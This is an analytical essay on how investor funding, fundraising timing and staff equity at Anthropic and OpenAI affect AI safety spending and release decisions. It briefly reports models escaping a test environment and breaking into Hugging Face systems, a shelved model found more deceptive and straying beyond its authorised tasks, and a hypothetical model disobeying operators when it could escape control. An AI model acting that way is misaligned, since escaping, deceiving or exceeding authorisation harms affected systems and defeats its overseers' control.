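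A valuation of 20 times annualised revenue is realistic. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as roughly $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion by the end of May. Its valuation was about 27 times revenue in the February round and 21 times in the May one.

In the example, existing shareholders, including founders and staff, lose the $2.4 billion. The new investors gain it, so they would rather buy before the model is released. Pressure for an early release should therefore come mostly from existing shareholders.

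The example also assumes that investors ignore a model until it is on sale. If the lab shows it to them privately, they may pay nearly as much as they would after its release. A model that fails publicly during a funding round could lower the price investors will pay, which gives executives a reason to hold back a model they distrust.

The most important assumption is that the lab cannot postpone the funding round. A lab with a year's cash can finish testing before raising money, but one with two months' cash cannot. Even a lab that can wait may fear that a rival will reach investors first. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, when Anthropic filed its draft prospectus in June 2026, analysts argued that listing first could be decisive because investors might not want two huge AI listings at once.

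### When a lab has plenty of cash

Anthropic could easily have postponed a round in 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, in addition to the $131 billion it had not spent. Before those figures came out, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* had described the company as having more money than it could spend.

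Yet Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, wrote that Anthropic "still needs the money" and that no frontier lab could stay away from investors for long. The two views are compatible because Anthropic has promised to buy so much computing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts these commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. The $249 billion that Anthropic had after listing would cover less than a third of the larger figure. If that figure were paid evenly over ten years, it would come to $80 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year.

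Anthropic has no urgent need to sell shares by a particular date, but its revenue has to keep growing for years. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others. But its customers can cut their spending quickly.

Dario Amodei described this danger in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that a lab could go bankrupt if it bought computing power on the assumption that its revenue would grow tenfold a year and the growth came a year late. He also said that Anthropic was under an "incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder.

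The interview appeared the day after Anthropic announced its $30 billion round, so a shortage of cash can't have been the main source of the pressure. Amodei linked the pressure to maintaining the company's growth and did not say investors had asked for anything. His remark is good evidence that a safety-minded lab feels commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that this pressure has changed a release date.

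Computing bills put steadier pressure on a lab than a funding round does, because a two-month delay costs about two months of the extra sales a release would bring, whenever it happens. Slower development might even save money, as Primack points out, because a lab that trains fewer models needs less computing. However, the lab can save only on computing it has not yet promised to buy.

### Four decisions and the money around them

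The table sets four well-known decisions beside nearby funding events. Two look hasty or less strict, and two look cautious.

| Decision | Nearby funding events | The lab's stated reason | Do published accounts name investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024: OpenAI launches GPT-4o after about a week of safety testing | $6.6bn round closes in October 2024 | OpenAI denied cutting corners | No. They name the launch date and a Google event |
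| February 24, 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | $30bn round announced on February 12 | Pausing alone would not help while rivals continued | A critic compares the dates with valuations but claims no cause |
| April 7, 2026: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Amazon and Google investments later in April, $65bn round in late May | The model could help attackers find and exploit software flaws | Not as a reason for the restriction |
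| September 28, 2026: press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Draft prospectus filed on June 8, listing postponed by September | The model fell short in alignment tests | No |

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to release the model before Google's developer conference, which began the day after the launch.

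Of the four decisions, this one came when the lab most needed money. OpenAI reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so it would soon have to find new investors. But its talks with new investors became public only in late August, and even a lab without investors might want to launch before Google, because attention brings customers.

**Anthropic's promise to pause.** From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version made a much narrower commitment, to delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a critical post on LessWrong, agrees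 that Anthropic had hoped rivals would make similar promises and that they did not.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the promise existed when Anthropic was worth $4 billion, was still in place at $183 billion, and was gone at $380 billion. It also states that this sequence does not prove causation.

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that Anthropic dropped its promise to help raise its next round. Anthropic kept the promise in the years when it had the least cash, and dropped it twelve days after announcing $30 billion of new money. But the promise probably restricted Anthropic little while its models were too weak to trigger a pause. It became more restrictive as the models improved, and the company's valuation rose over the same period. Investors in the May round may also have preferred a lab without the promise, though no published account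 quotes an investor asking for the change.

In the same month, Anthropic accepted a commercial loss on another matter. Nolan reports that it refused to agree that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products. Axios suggested in June that some investors might value the stock lower because of Anthropic's duty to the public, particularly if the dispute drew attention to that duty again. But by then investors had put in $65 billion at two and a half times the February valuation. The refusal concerned how customers could use the models, not when Anthropic released them, but it shows that a lab can displease a large customer and still raise money.

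Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. About seven weeks later it announced its $65 billion funding round, so it evidently did not need a general release to attract investors.

The restriction may even have raised Anthropic's valuation by making the model look too capable to sell freely. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had all invested in Anthropic, were among the organisations with access. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring, as Particle News notes, so it might have struggled to serve a large model to everyone. The decision counts against the idea that labs always rush releases before a funding round, but it doesn't show how much money Anthropic was willing to lose for safety.

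Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

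OpenAI was no longer close to selling shares to the public when it made this decision. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentioned reports in July that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. Sam Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). With no share price to negotiate that autumn, a delay would have cost OpenAI less than it would cost a company preparing to list, as the next-round explanation predicts. But a lab that refused to release a deceptive model on principle would have done the same. Customers did not have to wait long, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

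### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on June 1 and published a full version in October. In the full version, the company warned that it might delay, restrict or withhold models, and said that its success depended largely on having the best ones. Mills reports that the company also admitted that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

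In September, Amodei had published an essay urging AI companies to "pace" the development of frontier models. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company played down how much it would give up for safety. That could mean it expected investors to dislike a lab that volunteers for costly delays. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid promises that shareholders could sue over, since prospectuses are cautious legal documents.

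In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, published before the prospectus appeared, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models. He treated safety partly as a cost, but he also counted a serious failure as a risk to the investment.

Primack found investors' appetite unchanged in September, although Anthropic had just suggested measures that might slow its releases. OpenAI had suggested them too, and both companies could still sell much more of their existing models. On November 10, Anthropic began its roadshow, the meetings at which a company presents itself to potential shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). It offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. The listing raised $81.3 billion, even without the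 banks' extra shares.

The buyers invested in Anthropic even though it said it might delay its models, but they may have thought a long delay unlikely. The share price after Anthropic announces an expensive delay will be a better sign of their attitude.

On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement's signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want faster AI development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

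The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the promise Anthropic dropped in February. These criticisms are serious, but they concern the company's race with other labs and don't establish that investors caused the race. The statement came too late to have much effect on the listing, so the strong demand for shares is weak evidence of whether investors took it seriously.

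### Pressure after the listing

Once a company is listed, investors can reprice it every trading day instead of waiting for a private funding round. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt Anthropic's profits, its share price would react and investors would have reason to pressure the company. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, argues that the pressure to increase revenue could become inescapable. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its models safe and would not give in to business or political pressure.

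Shareholders cannot easily force him to break that promise, because the founders hold most of the votes. A lower share price would still matter if Anthropic wanted to sell more shares, buy another company with them or use them to pay staff. But a listed company can usually choose when to sell shares, so a single delay is less likely to coincide with a sale than when the company depended on private funding rounds.

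Quarterly results create a different kind of deadline. Suppose Anthropic gave investors a revenue forecast for the quarter and was counting on a new model to meet it. Moving the release from the last month of the quarter to the first month of the next might barely reduce revenue over a year, but the company would visibly miss its forecast. It could reduce this pressure by not giving such forecasts or by leaving room in them for delays. Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, so studies of other listed companies offer better evidence on quarterly pressure.

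Sharma proposes that before approving any launch, a lab's board should ask its finance chief to work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, computing bills, forecasts and pay. If the lab has already set money aside for the delay, its safety staff don't have to argue for missing a target at the last minute.

### What a proper test of timing would need

Anthropic raised money, or prepared to, so often in 2026 that a decision could easily look connected to fundraising just by chance. About two-thirds of the days in the year fall within 30 days before or after at least one of these events: the February round, the April investments from Amazon and Google, the May round, the June draft filing, the October prospectus and the November listing.

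The table also leaves out ordinary releases, because its four decisions drew attention through the arguments they caused. One missing release is an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, which came out in September 2024, three weeks before the company's $6.6 billion round closed. A release can also lead to fundraising, because a lab with an impressive new model has a good reason to raise money while investors are excited about it.

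Outside events can make the dates even harder to interpret. On June 12, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, the US government forced it to withdraw its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that outsiders could not easily tell this from a voluntary pause. Anyone comparing only the dates might have counted the withdrawal as evidence that a lab will hold back its models just before going public.

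A proper test would compare the release date a lab planned before it began fundraising with the actual date. It would cover every major model, including those the lab postponed or abandoned, and record how long each one spent in safety testing. It would also record how many months of cash the lab had, since the pressure to release early should be strongest when money is short. Google DeepMind would make a useful comparison because it holds no funding rounds of its own. If its testing times got shorter in the same months as OpenAI's, competition would be a more likely explanation than fundraising.

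Even with all that information, there might be too few releases to detect an effect. Suppose labs normally test a model for eight weeks but cut this to six before a round, and testing times typically vary by about three weeks for other reasons. A researcher would need about 35 releases before rounds and 35 at other times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Combining several labs would provide more releases, but the labs' models and testing methods differ.

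Researchers could test this using sudden changes in labs' need for money. If a market slump closed off funding for reasons unrelated to AI safety, they could see whether labs with little cash shortened their tests while richer ones did not. They could settle individual cases much faster with internal messages. An email that moved a launch forward to get the model out before investors set a price would be stronger evidence than any of the dates in the table.

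## Does investor money shrink or enlarge safety spending?

A lab that raises billions can spend more on safety while spending a smaller share of its budget on it. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year, including $100 million on safety. After raising money, it spends $10 billion a year, including $300 million on safety. Its safety spending has tripled, but safety's share of the budget has fallen from 10% to 3%.

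Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what safety work the lab needs to fund. Some safety research costs about the same whatever the lab's size, while the cost of monitoring AI systems rises with the amount of work they do. Suppose the lab needs $50 million a year for research and 6% of its total spending for monitoring. At first it needs $110 million for safety and is $10 million short. After raising money it needs $650 million and is $350 million short, even though it spends three times as much on safety as before.

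### Why the figures are unreliable

Labs do not report safety spending in a common form, and much of the work would be hard to classify if they did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also helped turn early models into assistants that people would pay for, so a lab could reasonably count the cost as safety, product development or both.

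The size of a separate safety team can also be a misleading measure of safety spending. In 2024 OpenAI said it had merged a safety team into its main research division. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the change seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt it. Safety researchers who work beside the people training the models may have more influence, though managers can also move them to other work more easily. Counting published papers would miss any methods that a lab keeps secret.

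### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It later folded the team into its research division.

OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would not grow as the company acquired more. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then and gave the team 5 units a year for four years. If OpenAI's total use doubled each year, from 50 units in the first year to 400 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 10% to just over 1%, even though OpenAI had kept its promise.

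*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI never came close to keeping that promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it received far less than 20% through the company's quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

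One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI could in theory have supplied 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. But it closed the team after ten months, when it had about 25 members. Sam Altman later described the promise as covering safety work across the whole company, which makes the promise much harder to check.

Executives, not investors, turned down the team's requests. Kahn reports that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team no, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. When Leike resigned, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Chips were scarce, and any that the team used could not serve customers or train the next model. More money from investors would have helped only if OpenAI could buy more chips with it, and the product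 teams would have wanted those chips too.

Investors may still have contributed indirectly to the team's shortage of computing power. Five sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Microsoft and other investors had pushed for Altman's return, which helped defeat Sutskever, the one person with enough standing to win computing power for the team. But nobody has reported that these investors took any interest in the team's budget, and another source told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the start.

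OpenAI lost safety staff as well. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of future, more powerful systems had fallen from roughly 30 to about 16. Leike and one of the eight, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, moved to Anthropic. Investors also fund Anthropic, so counting only OpenAI's staff would exaggerate the loss of investor-funded safety research.

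### Testing in days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that they described fewer resources as well as less time.

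Money can make up for some of the lost testing time. Ten people testing for 26 weeks do 260 person-weeks of work, and a rich lab could try to fit the same work into one week with 260 people or with automated tests. But testers often need to study one result before they know what to try next, and extra staff can't shorten that process much. The comparison with GPT-4 may also be a little unfair to OpenAI, because a lab can reuse tests it designed for earlier models.

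Sources blamed OpenAI's cut in testing time on competition from Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A shortage of money doesn't explain the cut, since SoftBank had agreed to its large investment in OpenAI only weeks earlier. Meta and Google could pay for their AI work from their other businesses, so OpenAI would have faced much of this competition even if no venture fund had invested in AI. xAI, however, needed outside investors to become a serious rival. Investors can therefore shorten testing at one lab by funding another, even if they don't want either lab to neglect safety.

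### The slowdown of August 2026

The clearest recent increase in safety spending followed an accident. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, some OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from new security measures.

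OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. It estimated that monitoring would require roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. The share of OpenAI's total computing would be smaller. For example, if the monitored work took up 30% of the total, monitoring would require another 6%. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company promised not to pass the cost on to customers. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

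OpenAI did all this while some of its investors were unhappy with its growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and shareholders wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, according to press reports cited by 刘 (2026) in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI's actions are good evidence that a lab can increase safety spending when its investors would prefer faster growth.

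It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so without an embarrassing accident. The slowdown also had little effect on the products customers were about to receive. Altman still expected new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. Some commenters wondered whether the pause was marketing or an excuse for disappointing training results, and 刘 points out that outsiders could hardly tell the difference.

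OpenAI's large losses also support the argument that investor money pays for safety. The company spends far more than it earns, so it can run an expensive monitoring system only because investors cover the difference, although they also paid for the training that made the monitoring necessary.

### What large rounds can buy

The best case for raising money is that some safety research requires the most capable models. The Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Another example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers could develop it only after labs had built models that reason in this way.

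This argument is partly circular, because more capable models create some of the problems that the research has to solve. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less on chain-of-thought monitoring as its models improve, partly because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. A lab could therefore raise money, train a better model, develop a new safety method and find that the next model makes that method less useful.

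Anthropic said in May 2026 that its $65 billion round would support safety research, including work to understand what happens inside its models, as well as more computing and product growth (summarised in eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). This list doesn't show how much each purpose will receive, though even 1% of the round would be $650 million.

The amount a lab raises is also a poor guide to how much it spends. Mowshowitz's figures show that Anthropic had used little of its investors' money before it listed. If one of its safety teams couldn't get enough computing power in 2026, the reason was probably a chip shortage or a decision about priorities. The directors' duty to the company's public purpose doesn't set a minimum safety budget.

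### Does the money go to safety work that sells?

Customers give labs another reason to pay for safety. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to the investment firm InterCapital. A bank that uses Claude wants it to follow instructions and protect confidential data. If safety research makes Claude more dependable, the bank may buy more, and investors who care only about revenue will support the research.

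The objection is that customers pay mainly to fix problems they can see. Pachocki's essay helps explain the objection by distinguishing goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment means a model tries to do what someone has asked, and Pachocki calls it extremely relevant in practice. Value alignment means a model keeps to good principles when its instructions conflict, when a situation is unfamiliar, or when it believes nobody is watching. Pachocki considers this kind more important in the long term.

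Suppose one fault makes a model misread 1% of invoices, and another would make it disobey its operators only when it could escape their control. A business using the model would find the first fault within days and demand a fix, but it might not notice the second for years. The lab could lose no sales over the second fault until it caused a disaster. Commercial pressure would therefore direct safety money to the first fault, even if the second were far more dangerous.

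OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to spend $1 billion on cyberdefence shows how safety spending can overlap with sales. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, reports that the company will help operators of essential services in the United States with AI tools, training and technical support. This could prevent serious harm, and it would also introduce many organisations to OpenAI's products. The cost to OpenAI may be well below $1 billion if it values its own tools at the price customers pay. The spending does little to show whether OpenAI's models would behave well without supervision.

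The objection goes too far if it implies that labs fund only the safety work customers ask for. OpenAI's new monitoring covers training inside the company, where no customer sees it. It may still protect revenue by preventing another Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI is paying for it before any customer has asked for it.

### Money for outside researchers

Investors can also increase safety spending outside the labs by raising the value of shares that charities and donors own. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, including rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of the stake's value, though it had received the stake only in October.

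The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown. It approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has also promised $25 billion over a longer period. Most of this money does not have to go to AI safety, because the foundation also funds medical research and work on jobs, as Fortune (2026) reported in March.

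Even the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI risks covers more than model safety. Its other three areas are biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million of grants. The foundation intends the model safety grants to pay for independent testing, industry standards and basic research, including work that a lab's customers might never fund.

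Other donors' money depends on the labs' success too. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimates the next wave of such funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed, but OpenAI has postponed its listing.

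These donors can support research that the labs would rather avoid, but much of their wealth depends on the labs' share prices. If an outside group persuaded Anthropic to stop training new models for a year, the pause could reduce the value of the shares that were going to pay for the group's next grant.

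## Which way does staff equity push?

Lab employees' wealth also depends on the share price. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though people who joined early hold far more than recent hires. Employees with that much equity may not want the company to delay a release, but they may also be rich enough to resign if they object to it.

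### How staff earn and sell their shares

Labs pay staff partly in stock options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price, or in restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later. Until its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI used its own version, profit participation units, which entitled staff to part of the company's future profits.

Employees earn this equity gradually, a process called vesting. A typical grant vests over four years, and someone who leaves early keeps the vested part and loses the rest. Many startups also make new staff wait a year before anything vests. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its waiting period, partly so that new employees would take risks without worrying about being dismissed before any shares vested.

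Staff with vested shares in a private company usually need its permission to sell, and they may owe tax on shares they can't yet sell. The main way to sell is through a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy the shares. The table shows the main sales, based partly on 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) and partly on press reports at the time.

| Date | Lab | Amount sold | Valuation | Buyer |
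|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | About $86bn | Thrive Capital and others |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5bn | $157bn | SoftBank |
| Spring 2025 | Anthropic | Undisclosed | $61.5bn | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $500bn | Thrive, SoftBank and others |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Less than the $5bn to $6bn investors offered | $350bn | Outside investors |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI | $7bn | $852bn | OpenAI |

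Outside investors influence the price even when they buy nothing. OpenAI used its own money for the 2026 purchase but paid the price investors had agreed to in the March funding round. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, estimated that staff at the two labs had cashed out $14 billion.

Anthropic's staff sold fewer shares in early 2026 than investors wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests some were waiting for the stock market listing. If so, they were right to wait, because the listing price was roughly three times the price in the earlier sale.

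### What a delayed release would cost an employee

Suppose an employee received 4,800 shares, vesting at 100 a month over four years, and has worked at the lab for two years. Each share is worth $1,000, so the employee has $2.4 million in vested shares and another $2.4 million still to earn. They plan to sell 500 shares in a tender offer next month.

The lab then postpones a release, and investors cut its valuation by 15%. On paper the employee loses $720,000, half of it on shares that haven't vested. But if the price recovers once the model is out, the employee permanently loses only $75,000, because the 500 shares sold in the meantime bring in $425,000 instead of $500,000. Cancelling the tender offer would hurt the employee more, because they might have to wait a year for another chance to sell.

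A colleague with newer stock options could lose a larger share of their equity's value. If each option let them buy a share at $900, it would bring a profit of $100 today and none after the price fell to $850.

The employee could also benefit from the delay. Even if the 15% fall were permanent, they would be better off on average if releasing the untested model had more than a 30% chance of halving the share price. Most employees, like founders, have their wealth concentrated in one company, so they have reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company.

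Resigning would cost this employee all $2.4 million of their unvested shares, over three times the paper loss from the fall in price caused by the delay. So equity probably does more to discourage people from quitting over safety than to make them oppose a delay. A rival lab could reduce the loss by offering new shares, but an employee who thinks the whole industry is reckless can't accept that offer.

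### After Anthropic's listing

When a company lists, its staff and earlier investors usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling their shares for some months. Anthropic is releasing shares from lock-up in stages. Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the listing price of $83.

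Staff and investors together can sell another 303 million shares from December 15, 303 million from January 5, 353 million from January 19 and 353 million from February 2. The largest release, 1.7 billion shares, comes on the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. More will follow after each later earnings report, roughly every two weeks, until holders can sell everything.

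This schedule gives staff a reason to care about quarterly results, because many will be able to sell just after the market reacts to them. But it gives staff many chances to sell, so a delay before any one date matters less than one just before a yearly tender offer.

The share price also moves a great deal for other reasons. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and ended that week at $88.30. That drop, which was not caused by a delayed release, reduced the value of 10,000 shares by $232,000.

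Some employees may have little control over when they sell their shares. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports that Anthropic considered making rank-and-file staff use preset trading plans, which fix the timing or price of sales in advance. These plans help prevent insider trading, but they could also make an employee sell at a low price during a delay when the employee would rather wait.

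Employees who sell their shares early have less at stake in the share price. According to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt staff who had kept theirs. An Anthropic employee who sells most of their shares to avoid a similar loss will have less to lose from the company's next delay.

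### How equity can keep staff quiet

The clearest case of a lab using equity to discourage criticism came to light in May 2024. Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or mentioning that the ban existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude people from tender offers, which would have left them with units they could not sell.

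Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had quit that April, refused to sign. He believed refusing would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause embarrassed him and he had not known about it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them.

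OpenAI never carried out the threat, but nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of it. No report suggests that investors asked for these terms, though they helped make the threat powerful by paying so much for OpenAI's shares.

A company can also have this kind of power without a written ban, by limiting how much stock people can sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that, in at least two earlier sales, OpenAI had let current staff sell up to $10 million each but former staff only $2 million. OpenAI then said it would apply the same limit to both groups. Before that change, an employee who was thinking of leaving had a financial reason to stay until the next sale.

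Also in June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking AI companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. This suggests people find it safer to speak after leaving, though the current staff may have been protecting their jobs rather than their shares.

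Equity may also encourage staff to speak up against caution. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return while a sale of their shares was pending, although many had other reasons to want him back.

### Why some staff speak out anyway

Several employees have criticised their labs even though silence would probably have paid better. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry on September 8, 2026. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety.

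Coxon left about ten weeks before the listing, so he probably gave up shares that were about to become much easier to sell. The size of his grant isn't public, and he may have kept some equity from OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon the day after Coxon left, but did not resign. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought the risk from current models was low.

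Some people suspected that Hubinger's remarks were a publicity stunt. State of AI finds this unlikely, because the banks preparing the listing would hardly have wanted such a message weeks before Anthropic began selling its shares. The remarks are good evidence that owning equity doesn't always keep people quiet, but a prominent researcher whom any rival would hire risks less by speaking out than a junior one.

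Staff have also acted together. In early 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US military. In July, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly urged the United States to control the pace of AI development, according to a headline linked in 李's *IPO前再套现*. Strict limits on development could reduce the value of the signers' shares. But employees risk much less by signing an appeal to the government than by resigning, and limits that apply to every lab would not give competitors an advantage.

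The broadest report of dissent came less than a week after Anthropic's listing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

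An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

This report makes it hard to argue that wealth has stopped lab employees from worrying about safety. It is weaker evidence on whether wealth stops them from acting on those worries, because the sources spoke anonymously. The report also doesn't show how common these worries are, since a journalist asking about safety is more likely to hear from people who are alarmed.

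Wealth makes it much easier for employees to act on such worries. Someone with $10 million can resign without finding another job, and losing another $10 million in unvested shares would barely change how they live. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raises the possibility that many newly rich staff will leave. If the most safety-minded are among them, Anthropic could lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous release.

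Anthropic's staff lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor, which gives them one reason to stay. Those votes have no cash value, so they matter mainly to people who want a say in how the company behaves.

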